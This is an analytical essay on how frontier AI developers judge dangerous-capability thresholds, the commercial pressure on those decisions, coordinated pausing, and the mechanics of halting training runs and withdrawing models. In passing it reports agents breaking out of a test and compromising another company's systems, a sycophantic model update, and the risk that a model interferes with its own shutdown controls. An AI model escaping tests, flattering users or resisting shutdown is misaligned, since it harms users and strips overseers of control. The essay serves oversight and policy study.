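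Such trials are also too slow to trigger a stop. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Writing for METR, a co-author of the study proposed running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. If a trial revealed more danger than expected, the company could tighten safeguards on a model already in use. This wouldn't help if the company had published the model's weights, since it couldn't take them back.

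### Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the staff surveys

By November 2025 Anthropic was having trouble with a different threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, and Opus 4.5 only just reached them.

Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 18 of the employees who used the model most for programming, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. The company concluded that the model was below the threshold, because it would struggle to work coherently for weeks, collaborate with colleagues and judge situations as a junior researcher would. These are good reasons, and the conclusion was probably right. But Anthropic had chosen the benchmark scores in advance, and once the model reached them, the decision depended on opinion.

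It had also become difficult to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold for helping a state's weapons programme. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was more helpful than earlier models but still made critical errors that produced unworkable protocols. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like. Anthropic had limited information about how such programmes work, so it was unsure which abilities would matter most to them.

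When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it again found that the model had not crossed the automated-research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". This time it asked 16 employees how likely it was that the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially chose something other than the lowest answer. After Anthropic contacted these five, 15 of the 16 were on record with the lowest answer, and one had never directly answered the question.

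The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 percent would have had to choose it. Even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have shown that the chance was below 5 percent, or below any other limit low enough for most people to consider the possibility ruled out.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified this problem and several others. The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help determine whether the model was over the threshold. Contacting only those whose answers implied higher risk might also have biased the result towards finding the model below the threshold, although METR found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. The survey would also miss a model that greatly sped up AI research without fully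 automating anybody's job.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that the model was automating research. The evidence from public use is persuasive, but it comes too late for a stop clause because a company can gather it only by releasing the model.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model that crossed this threshold needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written argument that the risk from the model pursuing harmful goals was acceptable. Anthropic had meanwhile made the finding less important by deciding to write that argument for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold. As with Opus 4, the company could manage the extra precautions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with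 the decision to release the model but thought the process was breaking down and wouldn't reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

### How Anthropic judged later models

Anthropic's February 2026 policy made the automated-research threshold considerably harder to reach, and the company has since found it easier to place models below it. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The policy also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed this way. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of its system card, Anthropic still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but had to rely on judgement because many of the tests had become too easy for the model.

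Whether a model has crossed a threshold is now most uncertain in biology. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons, but judged that it did not meet the threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the equivalent 2025 threshold, which was whether a model could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state programme, but the newer threshold is whether it can stand in for rare experts. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and kept the existing biological safeguards for the version it released to the public.

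According to an article on gentic.news, gaps in measurement bias findings about whether a threshold has been crossed towards "not crossed". This is true unless the company applies a rule-out standard, because a missing or inconclusive test otherwise counts in the model's favour. Anthropic had added protections aimed at novel weapons anyway, according to the same article, so the finding made less practical difference than it might have.

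### The grey zone

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. He now thinks the original idea was based on an overestimate of how much could be learned from tests. The expectation was that a model would cross a recognisable line early enough for the company to stop, and that the evidence would be strong enough to support a campaign for government action. Karnofsky instead expects a long "grey zone", in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high.

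Karnofsky's example is Opus 4. More than nine months after activating the stronger protections, and despite a well-resourced controlled trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky described the trial's results as forthcoming, so he may have meant a different trial from the one by Hong and colleagues, but their inconclusive result illustrates his point.

A strict rule-out standard could keep a company paused throughout the grey zone. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone would seem deluded and alarmist. Its rivals would continue, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Governments would see no proof of danger and do nothing. He also saw pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because the opposite conclusion would have had such serious consequences.

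Defenders of the original approach can reply that early-warning thresholds, like those in Anthropic's first policy, exist for cases where the evidence is ambiguous. These thresholds include a safety margin so that a company stops before the danger exists. A company that stops at an early warning should therefore expect to have no proof of high risk, and waiting for proof would use up the margin.

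How long a company would have to wait depends on the size of the margin and the pace of progress. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer would pass through Anthropic's original sixfold margin in about nine months. Nine months is a very long pause for a company with impatient customers, but little time to build defences against spies or persuade a government to act.

Companies have struggled to establish such margins. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to provide the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict so precisely how abilities would grow. But the experience with Opus 4.5 suggests that imprecise warnings can still work. The model reached the benchmark scores that served as early proxies for the automated-research threshold while it was, in Anthropic's view, still short of the threshold itself. The company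 got its warning in time, but it had no rule for what to do next other than look for more evidence.

The two sides mostly agree about how poor the evidence is but disagree about what a company should do in the meantime. The answer probably depends on how burdensome the precautions are. If the company can add a filter or write a report, it should do so at a fairly low probability of danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Several frameworks already have lower tiers that trigger such measures. The decision is harder when no easy precaution is enough. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to protect a model's weights from the most capable governments within a couple of years, short of a pause or something equally disruptive. Lower tiers would give a company more time to prepare, but it would still have to choose between stopping and accepting the risk, as OpenAI had to with Astra in August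 2026.

### Ways to test the judgement

A company could re-examine its past threshold decisions. For each earlier model, it would assemble the evidence it had at the time, remove the model's name and the outcome, and give the file to people who took no part in the original decision. It could then compare their findings with what it has learned since. It could also rerun the old tests on the old models with current elicitation techniques. If the scores rose sharply, the original testers missed a lot, and current testers may be missing just as much.

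Replays are better at revealing false alarms than missed crossings, since few past models are likely to have crossed the higher thresholds. To test for misses, the organisers could add invented files about a model that has clearly crossed the threshold. They could also train a model in some harmless but unusual skill, teach it to hide the skill in ordinary tests, and see whether the evaluation team finds it. No company appears to have published a full replay. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 decision came closest. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed about whether Anthropic's evidence was enough to show it, a disagreement that a simple vote on whether the model had crossed the threshold would not have revealed.

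Another method is to give the same mixed evidence to several independent panels and measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading because panels sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two panels each judge 50 files, each finds a crossing in 10 of them, and they reach the same verdict on 40. They agree 80 percent of the time, but panels choosing at random at those rates would agree 68 percent of the time. Their agreement exceeds chance by only 12 of a possible 32 percentage points, or about 38 percent. If agreement is that low, the choice of panel could easily determine whether the company stops. Panels should also estimate the probability that the threshold has been crossed. If they are asked only whether a crossing is more likely than not, a panel that puts the probability at 10 percent and one that puts it at 45 percent will both vote "not crossed".

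Nobody seems to have done this with a real threshold decision, but a study connected with the biology trial gives some idea of what to expect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The typical respondent expected 12 percent of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent to do so with it. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were the furthest off, forecasting 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. This is evidence against leaving the judgement to subject experts alone, but it is weak because only 17 virologists took part.

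The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. A quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. After Parry and colleagues showed them the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Some of that convergence may have come from the new evidence and some from a wish not to stand out. A test of panels at an AI company should therefore record each panel's finding before its members see anyone else's.

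A company can also decide before testing begins which results will count. It would write down the tests, the effort testers must put into elicitation, the score that counts as a crossing, and any follow-up test that could overturn that score, then leave a copy with an outsider. A piece written for METR similarly urges companies to consider beforehand which trial results should make them deploy safeguards. Anthropic did part of this for Opus 4.5 by setting its benchmark scores early, but it left itself free to consider other evidence once the model reached them.

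Some flexibility is reasonable because tests can turn out to be badly designed. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for producing a virus after their trial had ended, because the original one was unrealistic given the materials they had supplied. They made the change before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour a particular result. A company that revises a test after seeing its own model's score could do so, because it already knows whether the revision will let the model pass.

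## Commercial pressure on the people who decide

Honest people can often disagree about what tests of dangerous abilities show, so it matters who weighs the results and what those people would lose by ordering a stop.

### Who can order a stop

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Staff experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, if only by replacing the chief executive |
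| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board, whose safety committee oversees the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Unclear, but presumably executives at its parent company, Alphabet |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about it afterwards. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers. Since the Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff, the chief executive would probably prevail.

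The directors could dismiss a chief executive who refused to stop, but the founders would have a large say in whether the dismissal lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares. Together with employees, they can also overrule the trust. Many of the people who could force the chief executive to stop therefore own part of the company.

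OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations. The company's 2025 framework did not name the group's members, so outsiders could not tell how many also had products to launch. The board's Safety and Security Committee is a more independent check. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had left it by the time OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment in September 2024, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

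Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework listed two councils inside Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples of bodies that might approve a response to a crossed threshold. It didn't specify which would make the final decision.

The evaluators can't order a stop, but a clear written finding from them makes a stop harder to avoid. They may also face consequences for being wrong, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others more cautious. In August, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups while preparing to sell shares to the public. Dividing the work among groups doesn't necessarily weaken it, but evaluators who report to a product manager have more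 reason to worry about a launch date.

### What they stand to lose

The law probably doesn't force Anthropic's directors to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the company's board could dismiss the chief executive at enormous cost to shareholders and still win in court if it had used a reasonable process to consider their interests.

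Investors can still sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would value the company less because of its public purpose. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, yet Mowshowitz reports that prediction-market estimates of the company's value fell by about 4 percent on the news. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A 4 percent fall from that value would be a loss of $70 billion, and the people who decide whether to pause would bear some of it, as would their colleagues.

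Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. So far, only one small piece of evidence shows how investors react to a delay. Anthropic announced its six-week postponement on 30 November, and by 4 December its shares stood about 45 percent above their offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, 2026). Other news may explain the price, but shareholders evidently didn't treat a short, voluntary delay as a disaster.

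A longer stop would be more expensive. Suppose Anthropic's revenue was growing by 45 percent a quarter and a stop held it flat for six weeks. If growth then resumed at the old rate, revenue on every later date would be about 16 percent lower than it would have been without the stop. This exaggerates the loss, since customers could go on buying more of the existing models and no company grows that fast for long. But customers do notice when a rival is ahead. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to complaints about several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. In November the two companies released new flagship models that roughly tied on the benchmark index of the research group Epoch AI, according to its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The gap is so small that a delay of weeks could put either company behind.

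Anthropic has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power, and presumably must pay much of that even when it isn't training a model. Executives would also worry that researchers who joined to build the most advanced models might leave for a competitor during a long pause, taking their knowledge with them. Staff who have yet to receive some of their shares have a reason to stay, but also a reason to hope that the evaluators find nothing that would require a pause.

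The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on people outside the company. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company can lose no more than everything it owns, however much harm it does. The 5 percent limit, which requires stopping when the chance of a crossing is above 5 percent, assumes that a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. If the company bears the full cost of an unnecessary stop but only a tenth of the harm from a missed crossing, its own interests favour stopping only when that chance is above about 34 percent.

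### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Karnofsky has described this pressure inside Anthropic before the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Under the old policy, as staff generally understood it, a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research would have needed security strong enough to keep out state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of such a model within two years. Karnofsky thought the security could not be ready by then without a pause or something like it.

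A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company, and Karnofsky expected the public to gain little from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made an unreasonable decision as a result, though he wasn't a neutral judge, since he was arguing for a looser policy.

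Commercial pressure can change the outcome even if nobody lies. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of models over the danger threshold. The team accepts a clean result because it is welcome, but when a model is flagged, someone suggests checking for a mistake, so the team runs a second, independent test and goes by that result. Each step sounds responsible, but together they raise the share of dangerous models that the team clears from 20 to 36 percent. An auditor could look for this by comparing how often the company repeated tests after unwelcome results and after welcome ones.

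Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences of an honest finding, so in most cases a bad conclusion in a Risk Report no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. He also thinks the old policy worked best when its demands were difficult but achievable. Under it, busy teams across the company cooperated on filters against weapons-related requests, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. He thinks the policy motivated people mostly because it set a public goal that leaders supported, and people expected embarrassment and poor performance reviews if they missed it.

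This may well produce franker reports, but partly by removing the stop that the findings were supposed to trigger. The company could instead keep the duty to stop and let people who wouldn't lose money from it decide whether a threshold has been crossed. It could also measure the pressure directly by giving two panels the same evidence, telling one that a crossing means a six-month pause and the other that it means an extra report. If the first panel finds fewer crossings, the consequences are influencing its judgement.

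### The Challenger launch

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is the best-documented case of decision-makers reversing the burden of proof under schedule pressure. On 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature they had experience with. The forecast was far colder, and they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints.

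NASA managers attacked the engineers' data, and one asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then left the conference call for about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its advice against launching. The next morning a seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

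Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the accident that contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they had to prove that it was unsafe. They couldn't, partly because they had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The commission also looked at the flights without damage, and found that seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights but on only three of the other 20. This was ample reason to doubt that the next launch was safe, though it didn't prove that the launch would fail.

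The same thing can happen at an AI company with a rule-out standard. If executives start asking evaluators to prove that a model is dangerous, they have abandoned the standard, even though the written policy is unchanged. A board could check for this by reading the minutes to see which side had to supply the proof. The board should also hear about disagreements among staff, since NASA's most senior launch officials did not know about the engineers' objection.

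The comparison has limits. Thiokol's engineers feared a specific fault in one part, and waiting for warmer weather would probably have taken days. An AI company may face a vaguer danger and a pause of months, with competitors ready to take its customers. The case is also famous because it ended in disaster, and nobody has a comparable record of launches that went well after managers overruled their engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damaged seals as normal over years of successful flights, and that managers had not knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule. If she was right, a company should worry about each small exception that causes no harm, as well as about one tense meeting before a launch.

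### The argument against stopping alone

Companies also have a principled reason for not stopping. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", The Next Web reported. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone unless regulators act. The argument depends on several premises, some much stronger than others.

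One company's restraint can reduce the danger to society, even though that danger depends on every developer. Suppose five companies each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The total risk is 9.6 percent, and it falls to 7.8 percent if one company stops. Anthropic (2023) wrote in its first policy that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

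The next premise is that competitors would carry on, and perhaps speed up. In the example, the pause would do more harm than good only if the risk from each of the other four companies rose from 2 percent to more than about 2.5 percent. That could happen if they gained the customers, staff and investment that the paused company lost. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, neither a good example nor an assurance that others would stop too would persuade those companies to pause.

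Recent events count against the strongest version of this premise, that no company ever stops alone. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. Both companies evidently thought they could withstand a limited stop. The most useful evidence on this point would be whether competitors sped up in response, but nobody appears to have measured that.

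A third premise is that the company that stops would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, leaving careless developers to set the pace. This is plausible for a pause of a year or more. But a company that stopped training for two months would still have its existing models, its researchers and most of its customers. A company with a two-month lead could also stop for that long without anyone overtaking it, although the size of its lead would be hard to know.

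The last premise is that nobody would heed the warning. Karnofsky expects a lone pause to look alarmist. He also thinks the leader of a race is in the best position to propose that everyone slow down. A company that had already stopped would have less to offer in such a negotiation. According to *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, the argument ignores many of the effects a lone pause might have. Governments might take a company giving up billions of dollars more seriously than another essay about the dangers of AI. Both predictions are untested, because no leading company has announced a long, open-ended pause on the ground that its own model was too dangerous.

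The argument works well against promising to stop for years whatever happens, but it is much weaker against stops of a few weeks or months. It also supports what investors would want. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic tells investors its business will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Executives could sincerely believe the argument and still examine it less critically than they would if it supported the opposite conclusion.

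### Pausing together

If the problem is that rivals carry on, developers could agree to stop at the same time. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. It would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Other developers would learn of the result from the company, a public notice or an intermediary, and would take the same steps. Everyone could resume after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety conditions.

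Alaga and Schuett's scheme could rely on public pressure, a formal agreement, a single auditor working for several developers, or the law. They left open how similar a model has to be before its developer must pause, which competitors would surely dispute. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities. The respondents could easily agree because they didn't have to decide how dangerous was sufficient.

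According to Fudan University, Anthropic also called in 2026 for the leading laboratories to set up a way to slow or pause together, and planned to convene officials, scientists and competitors to discuss it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept evaluators working inside the company, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing AI development to apply across the industry.

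Competition law is an obstacle because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whose answers appear in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

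Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing pauses with competitors. An auditor could reduce the need for such discussions, and a legal duty to pause would remove the need for an agreement. A company that pauses alone under its own published rule has much less to fear from such a suit, because it hasn't agreed anything with anyone, so the suit gives it less of an excuse not to pause.

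### Preparing to afford a pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said that during a pause, staff would put the missing security or other safeguards in place, and business partners would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's current policy doesn't include the financial promise.

Anthropic could still afford a fairly long pause. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the share offering. Its adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter, so the cash would last just over two years even with no revenue. That estimate is too optimistic because of the company's computing commitments. If all $800 billion came due evenly over eight years, which is a hypothetical schedule, the cash would cover about 16 months of those bills with no revenue. But Anthropic could keep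 selling existing models while training was paused, so a pause of several months is unlikely to bankrupt it, and its executives have more reason to fear falling behind competitors.

Money is only one of the things a company can prepare, and most of the others are easy to inspect.

| Preparation | How to test it | What companies are known to have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserves | Calculate the cost of stops lasting 3, 6 and 12 months, including unused computing power | Anthropic has the cash, but no published plan for using it this way |
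| Contracts that allow delay | Ask a lawyer what a three-month delay would cost under each of the largest contracts | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts against the policy |
| Other uses for computers | Choose replacement projects and check that they can run on the same machines | No published plan |
| Work for staff | Give each team a task for the first month, and ask researchers anonymously whether they would stay | No published plan, beyond the intention Anthropic stated in 2023 |
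| Decisions recorded in advance | Compare the final decision with the signed record | OpenAI sets some test thresholds before it has the results |

Companies may have plans that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic's contract review could be valuable, but the policy requires only "consistency", and a contract could meet that standard while making a delay very expensive. Alaga and Schuett repeat earlier advice not to promise release dates. Following this advice has little downside and removes one source of pressure.

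OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is close to a decision made in advance, but OpenAI doesn't promise to stop if one of those conditions occurs. For a stronger record, the company would write down before testing how long it will delay for each possible result, and the chief executive would sign the record and give the board a copy. The directors could then check whether the company sticks to these decisions as closely in a quarter when it misses its revenue target as in one when it beats it.

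## Carrying out a stop and keeping it in force

An order to stop takes effect only when engineers cancel particular computing jobs, close particular accounts and get other companies to do the same. Frameworks contain little about this work. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's clause on pausing development half marks because the commitment was clear but Meta didn't explain how it would stop development, contain the model in the meantime or withdraw a model already in use.

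According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward as long as they run only in data centres. Finding everything a stop order covers and keeping people from starting equivalent work elsewhere are probably harder.

### Stopping a training run

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume. To stop the run, an engineer saves a last checkpoint, cancels the job and confirms that the chips have stopped working on it. If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, an engineer who cancels without saving a last one loses at most an hour of training, so there is little technical reason to delay.

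Keeping the run stopped takes more care. Chips often fail during large runs, so companies typically use software that restarts a failed job from its latest checkpoint. Unless an engineer turns this feature off, the software may treat the stop as a failure and restart the run. Someone must also block new jobs from loading the checkpoint. If the company stopped because its security was inadequate, a thief would want the checkpoint, so engineers have to move every copy to safer storage or delete it.

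A developer that rents its computers may need the owner's help to carry out a stop. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests keeping large runs in one or a few known data centres and having a direct line to the operators, who could shut down the hardware at the developer's request. This would be a valuable fallback if an intruder, or the model itself, had interfered with the developer's own controls.

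### Withdrawing a model from staff and their agents

Removing employees' access mostly involves changing permissions. Stopping agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, is harder. They may have their own login credentials, run overnight on a schedule or start other agents. Engineers have to revoke those credentials, cancel the scheduled tasks and extend the stop to any customised copies of the model that teams have made.

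A company can't reliably carry out a stop if it doesn't know which of its agents are running. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents, according to *The Law of Stop*. The article also analyses 1,213 incidents of AI harm and finds no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, while cases such as fraud and deepfakes mostly lacked clear authority to do so. These figures are only a rough guide, because two language models classified the incidents and few of the incidents resemble a halt at a frontier developer.

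A company may also depend on the model it wants to switch off. For example, it may use the model to monitor other models, or to operate the software that would withdraw it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that no technical or operational dependency may prevent a rollback or emergency shutdown at any time, a requirement that engineers can test. If a dependency does prevent one, the system must restore the ability to shut down before the model continues with anything that affects safety. The fallbacks are to isolate the network, revoke credentials or cut off the underlying machines.

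Stopping abruptly can itself cause damage. In a chemical plant, a sudden shutdown can release the substance that operators were trying to contain, so they shut the plant down in a set sequence. Interrupting an AI agent halfway through moving a database might leave the database unusable. The stop order should therefore specify which tasks agents may finish, and by when.

### Withdrawing a released model

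*The Law of Stop* finds that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running, although Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for replacing one with a weaker model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, describe measures ranging from blocking particular users or limiting how much they can use the model to withdrawing it completely. They recommend that developers arrange fallbacks for customers and include the right to restrict access in contracts. In one of their examples, a company suddenly limits use of its model but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

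In a chat product, the company can move everyone to an older model by changing a setting. Business customers' programs usually request a model by name, so their requests will fail unless the company redirects them to the older model, which may behave differently enough to break the software. The company also needs enough computers running the older model to serve everyone at once.

Cloud companies that sell access to the model have to act too. They have procedures for retiring models, and *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Amazon's cloud service notifies customers and helps them move. Google has additional terms for revoking access to certain models, including Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. However, a procedure that relies on advance notice may not work in an emergency.

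Such a withdrawal can happen within hours, as it did after the US government's order of June 2026. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). By 9:26 pm Amazon had told its customers that Anthropic wanted access revoked for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that users had lost Fable by about 10 pm.

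That is just over four and a half hours, but the engineers may have needed much less time. Amodei was still talking to officials after learning that the order was coming, and nobody has published when Anthropic told its staff to begin. Earlier that day, according to an Anthropic source, the government had demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic could have met that deadline.

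The withdrawal was also broader than the order, which barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. A company can't carry out a narrow stop unless it already has equally narrow controls.

### Where a stop leaks

A stop is incomplete when the activity it was meant to end continues in another form or place. In the simplest case, engineers cancel one run and the freed chips go to a slightly smaller run that uses the same data and methods. A company may also halt one kind of training and continue others, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. This can be reasonable if only the halted work is dangerous, but someone has to make that case.

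Exceptions for research are harder to refuse because some of them are necessary. Staff may have to run a dangerous model to find out how to make it safe. But suppose a company pauses a training run with 20 percent of its computation left, and permits diagnostic jobs that each use up to 1 percent of the run's total computation. If each job starts from the checkpoint the last one saved, 20 jobs at the limit will finish the run. A cap on the jobs' combined computation would prevent this.

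A company that holds back a release can keep using the model internally. This does little harm if the danger is misuse by outsiders, but it defeats the purpose of the stop if the danger is that the model will act against its developers or speed up research on its successor. Cloud companies, contractors and outside testers can also still have copies.

Finally, a stop can lapse gradually. The executive who ordered it moves on to other work, and nobody is responsible for collecting the evidence needed to lift it. After two months, the stop looks like an oversight, and a manager who restarts the work may sincerely believe that the problem has gone away.

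### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI twice withdrew versions of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in 2025. Outsiders could follow the dates of both withdrawals, though neither was a stop under OpenAI's safety framework.

The first involved an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back overnight and paying users later on Tuesday, according to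 The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

So a company with a recent, working earlier version of a model could apply a partial remedy within hours and replace a very widely used model in about a day. Most of the delay came before the rollback began. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before its release, but the company went ahead because other tests looked good. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Both cases help show how quickly a company can withdraw a model, but not whether a stop would last, since OpenAI had little to gain from keeping either update.

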